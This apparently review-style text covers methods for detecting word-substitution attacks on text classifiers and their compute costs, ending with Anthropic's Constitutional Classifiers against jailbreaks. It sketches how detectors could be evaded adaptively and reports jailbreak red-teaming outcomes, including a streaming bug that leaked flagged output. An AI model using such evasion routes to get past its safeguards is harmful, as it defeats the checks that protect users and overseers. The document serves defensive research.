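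The baseline times suggest that the card was not running at full capacity. The IMDB reviews averaged 268 words and the SST-2 sentences 19, yet classifying the reviews took only 27% longer. Fixed overhead must have accounted for much of the time, unless the program truncated the reviews heavily. On a busy server, the running time could approach that of two passes.

In the same test, RDE took 76.8 seconds for 1,500 sentences. That seems too long for a detector that needs one forward pass per text, so it probably includes the time spent fitting the density.

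Against TextFooler, UAPAD's detection accuracy was 95.8% on AG's News, 84.1% on IMDB and 83.7% on SST-2. When the test set also included failed attacks, which a real service would receive too, accuracy fell to 88.6%, 78.3% and 80.7%. The reported F1 on IMDB was 72.6, but an accuracy of 84.1% on a balanced test set implies an F1 of at least 81. Either the set contained more clean than adversarial texts or one of the figures is wrong.

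### GradMask

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, use gradients to decide which words to mask. Their detector computes the gradient of the loss for the label that the classifier has just given, ranks the words by the length of their gradient vectors, and masks the top $K$ together. In their illustration, the attack changes "compelling" to "compel" in a sentence about a documentary, and GradMask masks "compel" and "documentary". It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its label $i$ changes by more than a threshold between the received text $x$ and the masked text $m$:

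$$\left(f(x)_i - f(m)_i\right)^2 > \tau$$

Masking should lower the model's confidence only a little on a clean text, because the remaining words still support the label. GradMask needs no training, only a choice of $K$ and $\tau$. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, because it runs the model on both the original and the masked text, although Moon and colleagues report no more than one forward and one backward pass.

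With RoBERTa on IMDB, GradMask detected BAE attacks with an AUC of 95.2, compared with 66.6 for FGWS. When set to catch 95% of the attacks, GradMask also flagged 8.9% of the clean reviews, and FGWS flagged 94.1%. Against PWWS attacks on AG's News, their AUCs were close, at 95.7 and 94.7. BAE attacks on SST-2 were again much harder to detect, and catching 95% of them meant flagging 61.7% of the clean sentences.

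The number of masked words, $K$, varies with the attack in these results. On IMDB it was one for TextFooler and three for PWWS and BAE. An operator has to choose $K$ without knowing the attack, so performance in practice could be somewhat lower.

Like *GradMask*, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses gradients to save passes. It modifies MLMD, the detector that masks words and has a language model fill the gaps. Many of the words MLMD masks are unimportant for detection, and gradients let the detector skip them.

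### Sharpness and TextShield

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, don't mask anything. They measure how much the loss can increase when the text's input vectors move within a small radius $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \leq \epsilon} \ell(x, y^*)$$

Here $x_0$ stands for the received text's input vectors and $y^*$ for the label the classifier gave it. Because an adversarial text lies close to the classifier's decision boundary, changing its input vectors slightly raises the loss much more than the same change would for a normal text.

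The detector approaches this maximum in steps because no formula gives it directly. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves the vectors in the direction that increases the loss, and brings them back if they have left the permitted region. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. After a fixed number of steps, some texts are closer to their maximum than others, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore shrink the steps as a text approaches its maximum and stop once it is close enough. They illustrate the search with 10 and 20 steps, and 20 steps take roughly as much computation as 40 forward passes. The detector needs no training data, but someone has to set the threshold.

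For BERT under TextFooler, sharpness reached an AUC of 98.8 on AG's News, 96.0 on IMDB and 92.8 on SST-2. Against a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning, the AUCs fell to 72.8, 90.7 and 75.1. In the same test, RDE's AUC against this stricter attack on AG's News was 67.0, although Yoo and colleagues had measured 97.5 with the same type of classifier. This 30-point gap for nominally the same detector, attack and dataset shows how much results depend on the way researchers assemble the test texts.

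*TextShield* (2023) describes a detector that combines several gradient-based measures of how much each word matters and processes them with four LSTMs, which need both clean and adversarial examples for training. Detection takes at least one forward and one backward pass per text, and more if the measures need separate passes. *TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an unrelated defence, also called TextShield, as a translation model that turns adversarial text back into its original form.

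### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

The most thoroughly tested recent detector of this type is Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS; Tuck and Verma, 2026). It ranks words by gradient, as GradMask does, but masks them one at a time, as WDR does. It measures how far the text's internal representation moves, rather than how much the label's score changes.

For a text $T$, the detector works as follows:

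1. It runs the classifier and averages the final hidden states of all tokens into one vector, the embedding $e(T)$.
2. A backward pass gives each word an importance score. If a word consists of several tokens, the detector adds up the lengths of their gradients.
3. The detector masks each of the $K$ most important words in turn, runs the classifier again and computes the new embedding $\tilde{e}_k$. The word's sensitivity is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

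$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T)\cdot\tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e(T)\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{e}_k\rVert}$$

4. It lists the importance and sensitivity of each word in the order of the text, with zeros for the words it did not test. A Bi-LSTM classifies this list as clean or adversarial.

In an example from the extended version of their paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) change "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" in the altered sentence moves the embedding by 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. Masking "film" or "severely" in the altered sentence moves it by 0.010 or 0.012.

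The added Bi-LSTM has 257,154 parameters, which take up about one megabyte at four bytes each. Nearly all of the computation goes into $K+1$ forward passes and one backward pass. With $K=20$, the setting in the main tests, a 161-word review takes 21 forward passes, compared with 162 for WDR.

GPS needs adversarial examples to learn from. The main test used 5,000 texts per setting for training and validation, half of them adversarial. Computing the features of these texts takes about 110,000 passes. Making the adversarial half takes about 2.8 million passes for IMDB reviews at TextFooler's usual number of queries.

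### Results in 18 settings

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB, AG's News and Yelp reviews, using RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later and somewhat larger model) as classifiers. The attacks were TextFooler, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, as BAE does. They used 1,000 test texts for each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. They had no official code for TextShield, so its results come from their own reconstruction.

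The table shows detection accuracy in percent, averaged over the six combinations for each attack. "GPS, random" masks 20 random words instead of the 20 most important ones.

| Attack | GPS | GPS, random | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 89.4 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

GPS averages 88.5% over all 18 combinations, sharpness 85.7% and TextShield 84.2%. The paper's abstract gives GPS's accuracy as over 85%, which is true of the average but not of every setting. GPS scores below 85% in five of the six BERT-Attack settings, with a low of 75.5% for DeBERTa on IMDB. Sharpness, which uses no adversarial training data, beat GPS in four of those six settings. GPS's overall lead therefore comes mainly from detecting misspellings, which a spell-checker can also catch.

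### Why random words detect less

Tuck and Verma found that masking a word moved the embedding farther in adversarial texts than in clean ones, by a factor of 1.93 for words ranked by gradient and 1.88 for random words. The embedding of an adversarial text therefore seems less stable as a whole, not just at the altered words. This fits the earlier finding that removing a word the attack didn't change can also have a large effect on WDR's scores.

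But detection with random words averaged 77.5%, 11 points lower than with gradients. Sensitivity varies from text to text, so many clean texts can be more sensitive than many adversarial ones even though the averages differ by a factor of two. Masking the altered words themselves gives clearer evidence. On Yelp with RoBERTa, the gradient ranking placed more than 80% of the altered words in its top 20 when an attack had changed up to six words.

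Tuck and Verma attribute the gap in accuracy to this better ranking. On AG's News and Yelp, settings that ranked the altered words higher also had better detection, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.72. On IMDB the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, and for DeepWordBug there was none. Random masking alone detected misspelt IMDB reviews with about 93% accuracy, so the detector doesn't need to locate the misspelt words there.

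The Bi-LSTM also normally receives a gradient-based importance score for each masked word. When the words are chosen at random, every score is set to 1, so the network loses one of its two sources of information. That loss may explain part of the 11-point gap. A test that masked random words but kept their gradient scores would separate this effect from the effect of word choice.

### New datasets, models and attacks

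GPS performed almost as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on. After training on Yelp, it reached an F1 of 0.883 on Yelp and 0.878 on IMDB. Changing the classifier had mixed effects. F1 fell from 0.886 to 0.827 when Tuck and Verma trained the detector on RoBERTa and tested it on DeBERTa, but rose slightly when they trained it on DeBERTa and tested it on RoBERTa.

The results for new attacks depend on which attack the detector trained on. These are GPS's F1 scores:

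| Trained on | Tested on | F1, same attack | F1, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |

A detector trained on misspellings almost completely fails on BERT-Attack's contextual substitutes. Its F1 was 0.649, lower than the 0.667 it would get by flagging every text in a balanced test set. In the same test, TextShield fell to 0.729, while the sharpness-based detector, which carried over only a threshold, scored 0.839.

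The abstract's claim that GPS generalises to unseen attacks without retraining therefore needs the condition that the training examples come from an attack that is hard to detect. An operator who can use only one attack program for training would do better with BERT-Attack than with DeepWordBug.

### How time grows with K

Tuck and Verma varied the number of words, $K$, from 5 to 50 with RoBERTa under BERT-Attack. Time grew linearly with $K$, but five words gave over 98% of the performance at 50, and the differences beyond five were smaller than 0.015 F1. Across the three datasets, GPS took 28 to 249 seconds depending on $K$, compared with 51 to 86 seconds for sharpness and 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield.

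The paper gives neither the hardware nor the number of texts for these times, so they are only useful for comparing the three detectors. GPS is the fastest at $K=5$ and can be the slowest at $K=50$. The accuracy results used $K=20$. If time is proportional to the number of passes, GPS would then take about 105 seconds on its slowest dataset, which is longer than sharpness takes and less than half as long as TextShield takes. In the extended version, Tuck and Verma write that TextShield takes 5 to 10 times as long as GPS, but the times above come close to that only for the smallest $K$.

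Since $K=5$ reduces accuracy so little, it is the better choice for most services. It takes six forward passes and one backward pass for any text with at least five words. This is close to the two passes that FGWS needs and far below the 45 that WDR needs for a short news item.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at many points between a blank input and the actual text, was less accurate than the ordinary gradient despite needing more computation. With RoBERTa under TextFooler on AG's News, going from 10 points to 100 raised the time per text from 0.043 to 0.296 seconds and accuracy from 79.8% to 82.3%. The ordinary gradient, which needs one backward pass, reached 88.7% in the main test of the same setting.

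### The price of access

The detectors differ in which parts of the classifier they need to reach:

| Detector | Access | Passes per text | Data needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, RDE | last hidden layer | 1 forward | classifier's training texts |
| UAPAD | input vectors | 2 forward | unrelated texts |
| GradMask | gradients | 2 forward, 1 backward | none, apart from setting $K$ and the threshold |
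| Sharpness | gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | none, apart from setting the threshold |
| TextShield | gradients | at least 1 forward and 1 backward | clean and adversarial texts |
| GPS | gradients and last hidden layer | $K+1$ forward, 1 backward | clean and adversarial texts |

Most commercial interfaces return only labels, scores or generated text, so a company that rents its classifier cannot use any of these detectors on it. UAPAD also needs gradients, though only once, to compute its vector. Tuck and Verma suggest ranking the words with a substitute model's gradients, but GPS would still need the rented model's embeddings.

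Even an operator who hosts the model may have to change how it runs. A backward pass requires the graphics card to keep the intermediate results of every layer, which an ordinary forward pass can discard. Software built only to run trained models often has no backward pass, in which case the operator needs a second copy of the classifier in a training framework, which takes another 440 megabytes for a BERT-sized model.

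A detector with only black-box access has to go back to deleting words. *TextDefense* measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when it deletes each word, and flags the text if the effect is spread over many words, including ones unrelated to the task. It tests only a sample of the words to reduce the number of queries. Shen and colleagues also tried it on commercial online services, which don't expose gradients.

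## RTD-Guard and seven detectors timed on one machine

GPS and GradMask use gradients to find the suspicious words they mask, but a rented classifier doesn't expose gradients. RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, finds the words with a separate, publicly available network and then needs only two queries to the protected model. They also timed RTD-Guard and six other detectors on one graphics card. The timings allow a direct comparison of designs from the last three sections, although several seem to depend as much on the software as on the method.

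### Finding words that look replaced

The network is the discriminator from *ELECTRA* (2020), a method for training language models. During training, a generator network receives texts with about 15% of the tokens blanked out and fills the gaps with plausible words. The discriminator then labels every token in the result as original or replaced. If $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the token there after the generator has finished, the discriminator learns to minimise

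$$L_{\mathrm{RTD}} = -\sum_i \log p\big(\mathbb{1}(\tilde{x}_i = x_i) \mid \tilde{x}, i\big)$$

$p$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer. If the generator fills a gap with the original word, that word counts as original. The generator has about a quarter as many parameters as the discriminator, and developers discard it after training, according to *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024).

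A word-substitution attack also swaps words for plausible alternatives, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator as it is, without training it on attacks. RTD-Guard has four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The protected model classifies the received text $x$ and the masked text $x^m$.
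4. RTD-Guard flags the text if the model's confidence in its original label $c$ has shifted far enough:

$$\left(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\right)^2 > 0.09$$

The threshold corresponds to a shift of 0.3 in either direction. Zhu and colleagues square the difference to amplify large shifts, but squaring keeps the texts in the same order, so it has no effect on AUC. The last two steps are the same as in GradMask, but the two detectors differ in how they choose the words to mask and how many they mask.

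In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and an unaltered "chief" in the headline. The classifier then returned to the original label with 96% confidence. World news could have at most the remaining 4%, so the shift was at least 0.50 and the score at least 0.25.

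The detector doesn't have to find every altered word. An attack on a report about Olympic cycling changed eleven words, and masking five of them was enough to restore the label "sports" with 98% confidence. In an item about an adopted orphan, however, the detector wasted two of its five masks on punctuation left over from a badly converted apostrophe.

### Odd words and important words

Zhu and colleagues argue that the discriminator identifies altered words better than gradients do. Gradients identify the words that matter most for the current label. In an attacked text these often include the attacker's substitutes, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning, so masking several of them can change the label. In clean text, the discriminator tends to pick names, rare words and connectives, which the classifier can usually do without. When Zhu and colleagues masked more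 words, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed level or rose.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* uses gradients to choose which words to test and reports detection at least as good as testing every word. The two findings don't have to conflict. The paper's detector masks one word at a time and has a language model fill the gap, so a clean text probably loses less of its meaning than it does when GradMask blanks out several important words together.

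Finding the suspicious tokens matters more than whether they are then masked or deleted. On AG's News, at a false positive rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% to 100% of the attacks when it masked these tokens and 96.2% to 97.6% when it deleted them. Deletion is useful with a rented classifier that may not accept a mask token.

### The best scores in 11 of 12 settings

Zhu and colleagues tested the detectors on three datasets with four attacks, all aimed at BERT classifiers. TF-adj is the version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate in five of the twelve settings.

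| Dataset and attack | RTD-Guard | WDR | GradMask | RDE | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, TextFooler | 97.5 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 82.4 |
| AG's News, BAE | 98.1 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 65.0 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 98.1 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| IMDB, TF-adj | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.2 | 98.7 | 72.6 |
| Yelp, BAE | 98.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 90.4 | 62.4 |

RTD-Guard has the best catch rate, F1 and AUC in 11 of the 12 settings, counting a three-way tie at 100% as a win. The exception is TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE and WDR do better. RTD-Guard's results against BAE are especially good compared with FGWS's. BAE takes its substitutes from a masked language model, as did the generator that produced the discriminator's training examples.

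Some of the competing detectors might have scored higher if someone else had run them. For PWWS attacks on Yelp, Zhu and colleagues report a catch rate of 83.8% for RDE, while RDE's developers, Yoo and colleagues, report 92.7%. For BAE attacks on AG's News, the figures are 89.6% and 96.6%. RTD-Guard still beats RDE when the developers' figures are used, but its lead shrinks from 14 points to 5 in the first case and from 8.5 to 1.5 in the second.

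The perfect score on AG's News under TF-adj is based on few texts. Yoo and colleagues report that the attack succeeds on only about 5% of the items, which would be fewer than 400 of the 7,600 in the test set. Short texts may also be a problem, because five masks cover almost a third of a 16-word SST-2 sentence, compared with roughly a ninth of a 44-word news item. Zhu and colleagues did not test SST-2.

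RTD-Guard also sets its threshold on a validation set. It needs no adversarial training data, but someone still has to choose a threshold for each new task. An operator could do this with clean texts alone by fixing the share that are wrongly flagged. The discriminator must also match the language of the text, so an English one may fail on other languages.

The main gap in the tests is that Zhu and colleagues report no results for adaptive attacks. The discriminator is free to download, so an attacker could run it on each candidate text and keep only substitutes that it scores as original. An attacker might also add odd but harmless words to use up the five masks.

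### Perplexity filtering

The simplest detector in the comparison never queries the protected model. It has a language model, here GPT-2 from 2019, calculate how predictable the text is. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the language model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter flags texts whose perplexity is above a threshold, on the assumption that tampering makes text less predictable.

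*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on documents designed to deceive a search system. The filter easily detected the disorganised text that an older attack, HotFlip, produced, but it had difficulty detecting the more natural text that the paper's own attack produces.

Word substitution is hard to detect by perplexity because it usually leaves the text fluent. *SEPP* (2021) points out that inserting or deleting words damages fluency more than replacing them. Perplexity is also averaged over the whole text. Suppose an attack replaces one word in a 161-word review with a word that is 100 times less likely. Ignoring the effect on later words, perplexity rises by a factor of $100^{1/161}$, or about 3%, which is far less than the differences between ordinary reviews.

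At a false positive rate of 10%, the GPT-2 filter caught 69.5% of TextFooler's attacks on AG's News but only 23.0% of BAE's. It caught 13.9% of TF-adj's attacks on Yelp, barely more than the 10% it would catch by flagging texts at random. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, the filter caught only 31.7% of TextFooler's attacks on the short texts of SST-2, compared with 48.7% on IMDB. The same replacement would raise perplexity by a third in a 16-word sentence, which should make short texts easier to check, but clean sentences of that length probably vary too much in perplexity themselves.

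A stricter threshold catches more attacks but removes more genuine text. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) describes attacks that use unrelated texts a model judges to be similar. On the two datasets where filtering worked worst, thresholds strict enough to discard 80% or 90% of the attack texts would also have discarded about 85% to 90% of the genuine ones.

Language models can now write attack texts that are more fluent than genuine ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether a filter that flags unpredictable text could detect documents that an attacker plants in the collection a language model searches before it answers. The filter's AUC was 0.760 on one question-answering dataset and 0.548 on another, barely better than guessing. On a collection of financial texts it was only 0.197, because the planted documents were more predictable than the genuine ones, with an average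 perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1. Reversing the filter to flag predictable text would penalise the most clearly written genuine documents.

RTD-Guard also looks for words that don't fit, but it scores each token separately, using the text on both sides. It then masks the suspicious tokens and checks whether the classifier's confidence in its label changes. A rare name in an unaltered news item raises the perplexity, and RTD-Guard may well mask it, but it flags the item only if the confidence changes.

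### Seven detectors on 2,444 news items

Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on AG's News items from the TextFooler test, using a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The last column of the table shows the average catch rate over all twelve settings, again at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Detector | Total time (s) | Multiple of the classifier alone | Time per text (ms) | Attacks caught (%) |
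|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 1.0 | 3.6 | – |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 98.4 |
| MLE | 40.6 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 64.3 |
| RDE | 63.9 | 7.2 | 26.1 | 92.2 |
| FGWS | 78.3 | 8.8 | 32.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 123.1 | 13.8 | 50.4 | 35.4 |
| GradMask | 168.3 | 18.9 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| WDR | 384.1 | 43.2 | 157.2 | 95.8 |

RTD-Guard is the fastest and most accurate detector in this test. Zhu and colleagues describe its 35.3 seconds as "only marginally above" the classifier's 8.9 seconds, but it is about four times as long. A single user would not notice an extra 11 milliseconds, but an operator whose graphics cards are already fully occupied would need about four times as many to handle the same traffic.

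The two queries to the classifier take 17.8 of the 35.3 seconds, and the discriminator and masking take the other 17.5. Even if the discriminator took no time, the total would still be twice that of the unprotected classifier. With a rented classifier, the second query also doubles the bill.

At 45 passes per item, WDR should take 45 × 8.9, or about 400 seconds, which is only 4% more than its measured time. WDR needs more passes on longer texts, while RTD-Guard still needs two passes and one run of the discriminator, so RTD-Guard's advantage should grow with text length.

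### Times that the number of passes cannot explain

None of the other rivals has a pass count close to its own. FGWS queries the classifier twice, which should take 17.8 seconds. It must have spent most of the remaining 60.5 seconds, or 25 milliseconds per text, finding synonyms for rare words. If the replacements were stored in a table, FGWS might take about half as long as RTD-Guard.

MLE and RDE should take little longer than the classifier alone, but their measured times may include the one-off fitting, as RDE's may in the UAPAD test. Yoo and colleagues fitted RDE on 8,000 training texts. Running the classifier on those texts and the 2,444 test items would take about 38 seconds at 3.64 milliseconds each, close to the 40.6 seconds measured for MLE. Adding the 25 seconds that Yoo and colleagues report for estimating RDE's parameters gives 63 seconds, almost exactly RDE's measured time.

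This is an inference from the numbers, and neither paper confirms it. If it is right, both detectors would be faster than RTD-Guard once deployed. An operator who hosts the classifier could then use RDE to catch 92% of the attacks in little more time than an ordinary pass takes.

GradMask's time is also hard to explain. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to computing gradients, but its two forward passes and one backward pass should take about as long as three or four forward passes, or 27 to 36 seconds. The measured time is about five times that. The program may have processed texts one at a time or computed gradients that the detector doesn't use.

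The perplexity filter runs GPT-2 once per text, but Zhu and colleagues don't say which size they used. The smallest version is about the size of BERT and should take less than 50 milliseconds on a short news item, since the same card runs BERT in under four. The largest has about 14 times as many parameters as BERT, which would fit the measured time much better. With the smallest version, the filter would probably move up the ranking, though it would still miss most attacks.

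### Smaller discriminators

RTD-Guard's default discriminator is about three times as large as the BERT classifier. Zhu and colleagues also tested two smaller versions. The memory figures below assume four bytes per parameter, and the catch rates are again averages over the twelve settings.

| Parameters | Memory | Total time (s) | Time without the two queries (s) | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
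| 14 million | 56 MB | 28.8 | 11.0 | 95.7 |
| 110 million | 440 MB | 33.1 | 15.3 | 98.1 |
| 335 million | 1.34 GB | 35.3 | 17.5 | 98.4 |

The largest discriminator has a higher catch rate than the middle one in only six of the twelve settings, ties in two and does worse in four, although Zhu and colleagues write that larger discriminators perform progressively better across all attacks and datasets. The smallest one trails on average, and by 7 points against BAE on AG's News. The middle one uses two thirds less memory than the largest and loses 0.3 points on average, so it looks like the better default.

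The smallest version of RTD-Guard caught about as many attacks as WDR in less than a tenth of the time. The largest version has 24 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 1.6 times as long. The smallest discriminator took longer than the BERT classifier's own pass (11.0 seconds against 8.9), although BERT has eight times as many parameters.

Software overhead may be the reason. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, found that when a graphics card processes few texts at once, much of the time goes to the main processor starting each operation, while the card waits. Making a network's layers narrower then saves no time, although removing layers does. The 11.0 seconds also include splitting the text into tokens and building the masked copy, which take the same time with any discriminator.

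### Measuring the time fairly

Batch size could change the ranking. On an RTX 8000 card, Fernandez and colleagues measured 13.6 milliseconds for a BERT pass over one text and 13.4 milliseconds for four together. Zhu and colleagues don't report a batch size. WDR's copies evidently ran at the same speed as ordinary texts, but we can't infer the batch size from that, because it would be true whether both ran singly or in batches.

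If WDR's altered copies were run one at a time, running them in groups of four could at best cut its time from 384 seconds to about 96, making it faster than GradMask and the perplexity filter. RTD-Guard has less to gain from batching when texts arrive one at a time, because it makes only one altered copy and must wait for the discriminator before making it. When many texts arrive together, both detectors can fill the batches, and the number of passes matters more.

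A fair study would therefore time each detector both on single texts and in large batches, and report the batch size, numerical precision, software framework and hardware. For single texts in half precision, Fernandez and colleagues measured average speed-ups over ordinary PyTorch of 34% and 71% from two frameworks that compile the network in advance. Newer hardware isn't always faster. BERT processed single texts more slowly on an A100 card than on the older V100, even though the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high.

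The study should also run each program several times before timing it, because the first runs include loading and setup. Fernandez and colleagues averaged 100 passes after 10 warm-up passes. The study should give separate figures for memory use and for one-off work, such as fitting RDE or building a synonym table for FGWS.

Zhu and colleagues timed the competing detectors themselves, as developers of a new detector usually do, and had little reason to optimise anyone else's code. Independent testers could ask each detector's developers for their fastest version. They should include long reviews as well as news items, since 44-word texts show little of the difference in running time between a detector that makes two queries and one that tests every word.

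## Classifiers around a large language model: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A chat model such as Anthropic's Claude writes whole answers, unlike the classifiers that RTD-Guard and its competitors protect, so a developer can check the answer as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer while the chat model is still writing it.

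These classifiers also face a different kind of attack, the jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a chat model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak need not be an altered version of some other text, so the classifiers search for prohibited content rather than replaced words. Here that content is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because someone building a weapon would need answers to many questions.

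### Training data from written rules

Sharma and colleagues start with a constitution, a list of plain-English rules that names prohibited topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes prompts on each topic and answers to them, and another model removes accidental refusals. Programs then translate the examples, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply more harmless text.

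When a new danger appears, developers can update the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chat model. Classifiers trained without synthetic examples of permitted content caught far fewer attacks at the same limits on false alarms.

### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier processes the whole prompt and produces one token as its verdict. The output classifier has to work on unfinished text. It is a language model with an extra layer that produces a score after every token, an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$, training minimises

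$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimated probability moves away from the true label. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, included as a regulariser. The sum runs over every prefix of the answer, from the first token to the whole text, so the classifier learns to classify an answer before it is complete.

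When the score passes a threshold, the service stops sending text. It can't take back what the user has already received, so training gradually replaces the score at each token with the highest score up to that token. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it processes each token only once.

Stopping an answer early is only useful if the harmful part hasn't appeared yet. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts and found that in 117 of them (1.17%), the user would have received harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer. During testing, a software error also let up to 128 further tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant briefly appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because of it.

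### Results of the 2025 red-teaming

For the first version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to protect the same model. They then invited red-teamers, who attack a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten prohibited questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

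This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The improved version used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, for both classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers.

In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the improved version refused 19 more than the unprotected model did, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this increase is not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry, where the classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 harmless conversations in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. On difficult chemistry exam questions, the classifiers' false positive rate was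 26%.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system that guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. For five days, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions. By the end of the week, four of the 339 participants had, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could update them in a deployed system.

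### Counting tokens

Forward passes are a poor unit for chat models, because one prompt may be a thousand times as long as another and writing a token costs more than processing one. Sharma and colleagues count tokens instead. Suppose a prompt has $N$ tokens and the answer has $M$. The chat model costs $a$ per input token and $b$ per output token, and the classifiers cost $a'$ and $b'$. The input classifier processes $N$ tokens and writes one. The output classifier processes $M$ tokens and writes none, because it produces scores instead of text. The overhead is therefore

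$$\frac{a'(N+M) + b'}{aN + bM}$$

In 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and answers averaged 607. Anthropic's list prices at the time were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $0.80 and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. At these prices, the chat model costs 6.71 cents per exchange and the classifiers add 1.59 cents, or 23.8%.

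The paper reports 23.7%, so its figure is evidently the added cost relative to an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet at list prices, not a measurement of machine time. About 97% of the added cost comes from checking the prompt, because prompts were much longer than answers.

The calculation assumes that each classifier processes its text once. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to monitors that check a conversation repeatedly. In a conversation of ten 500-token messages, a monitor that processes only each new message handles 5,000 tokens in total. One that reprocesses the whole conversation after each message handles 27,500, and its total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. Storing intermediate results avoids most of this repetition.

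### Classifiers that write out their reasoning

A developer can also skip the training and instruct a chat model to act as the classifier. In the chain-of-thought version, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote an average of 233 tokens about each prompt and 250 about each answer. The table applies their accounting to the average exchange and to a hypothetical short one with 500 input tokens and 600 output tokens, assuming the reasoning is equally long in both. The percentages are relative to the cost of the unprotected chat model.

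| Pair of classifiers | Average exchange | Short exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 8% |
| Instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, verdict only | 89% | 32% |
| Instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | 100% | 100% |

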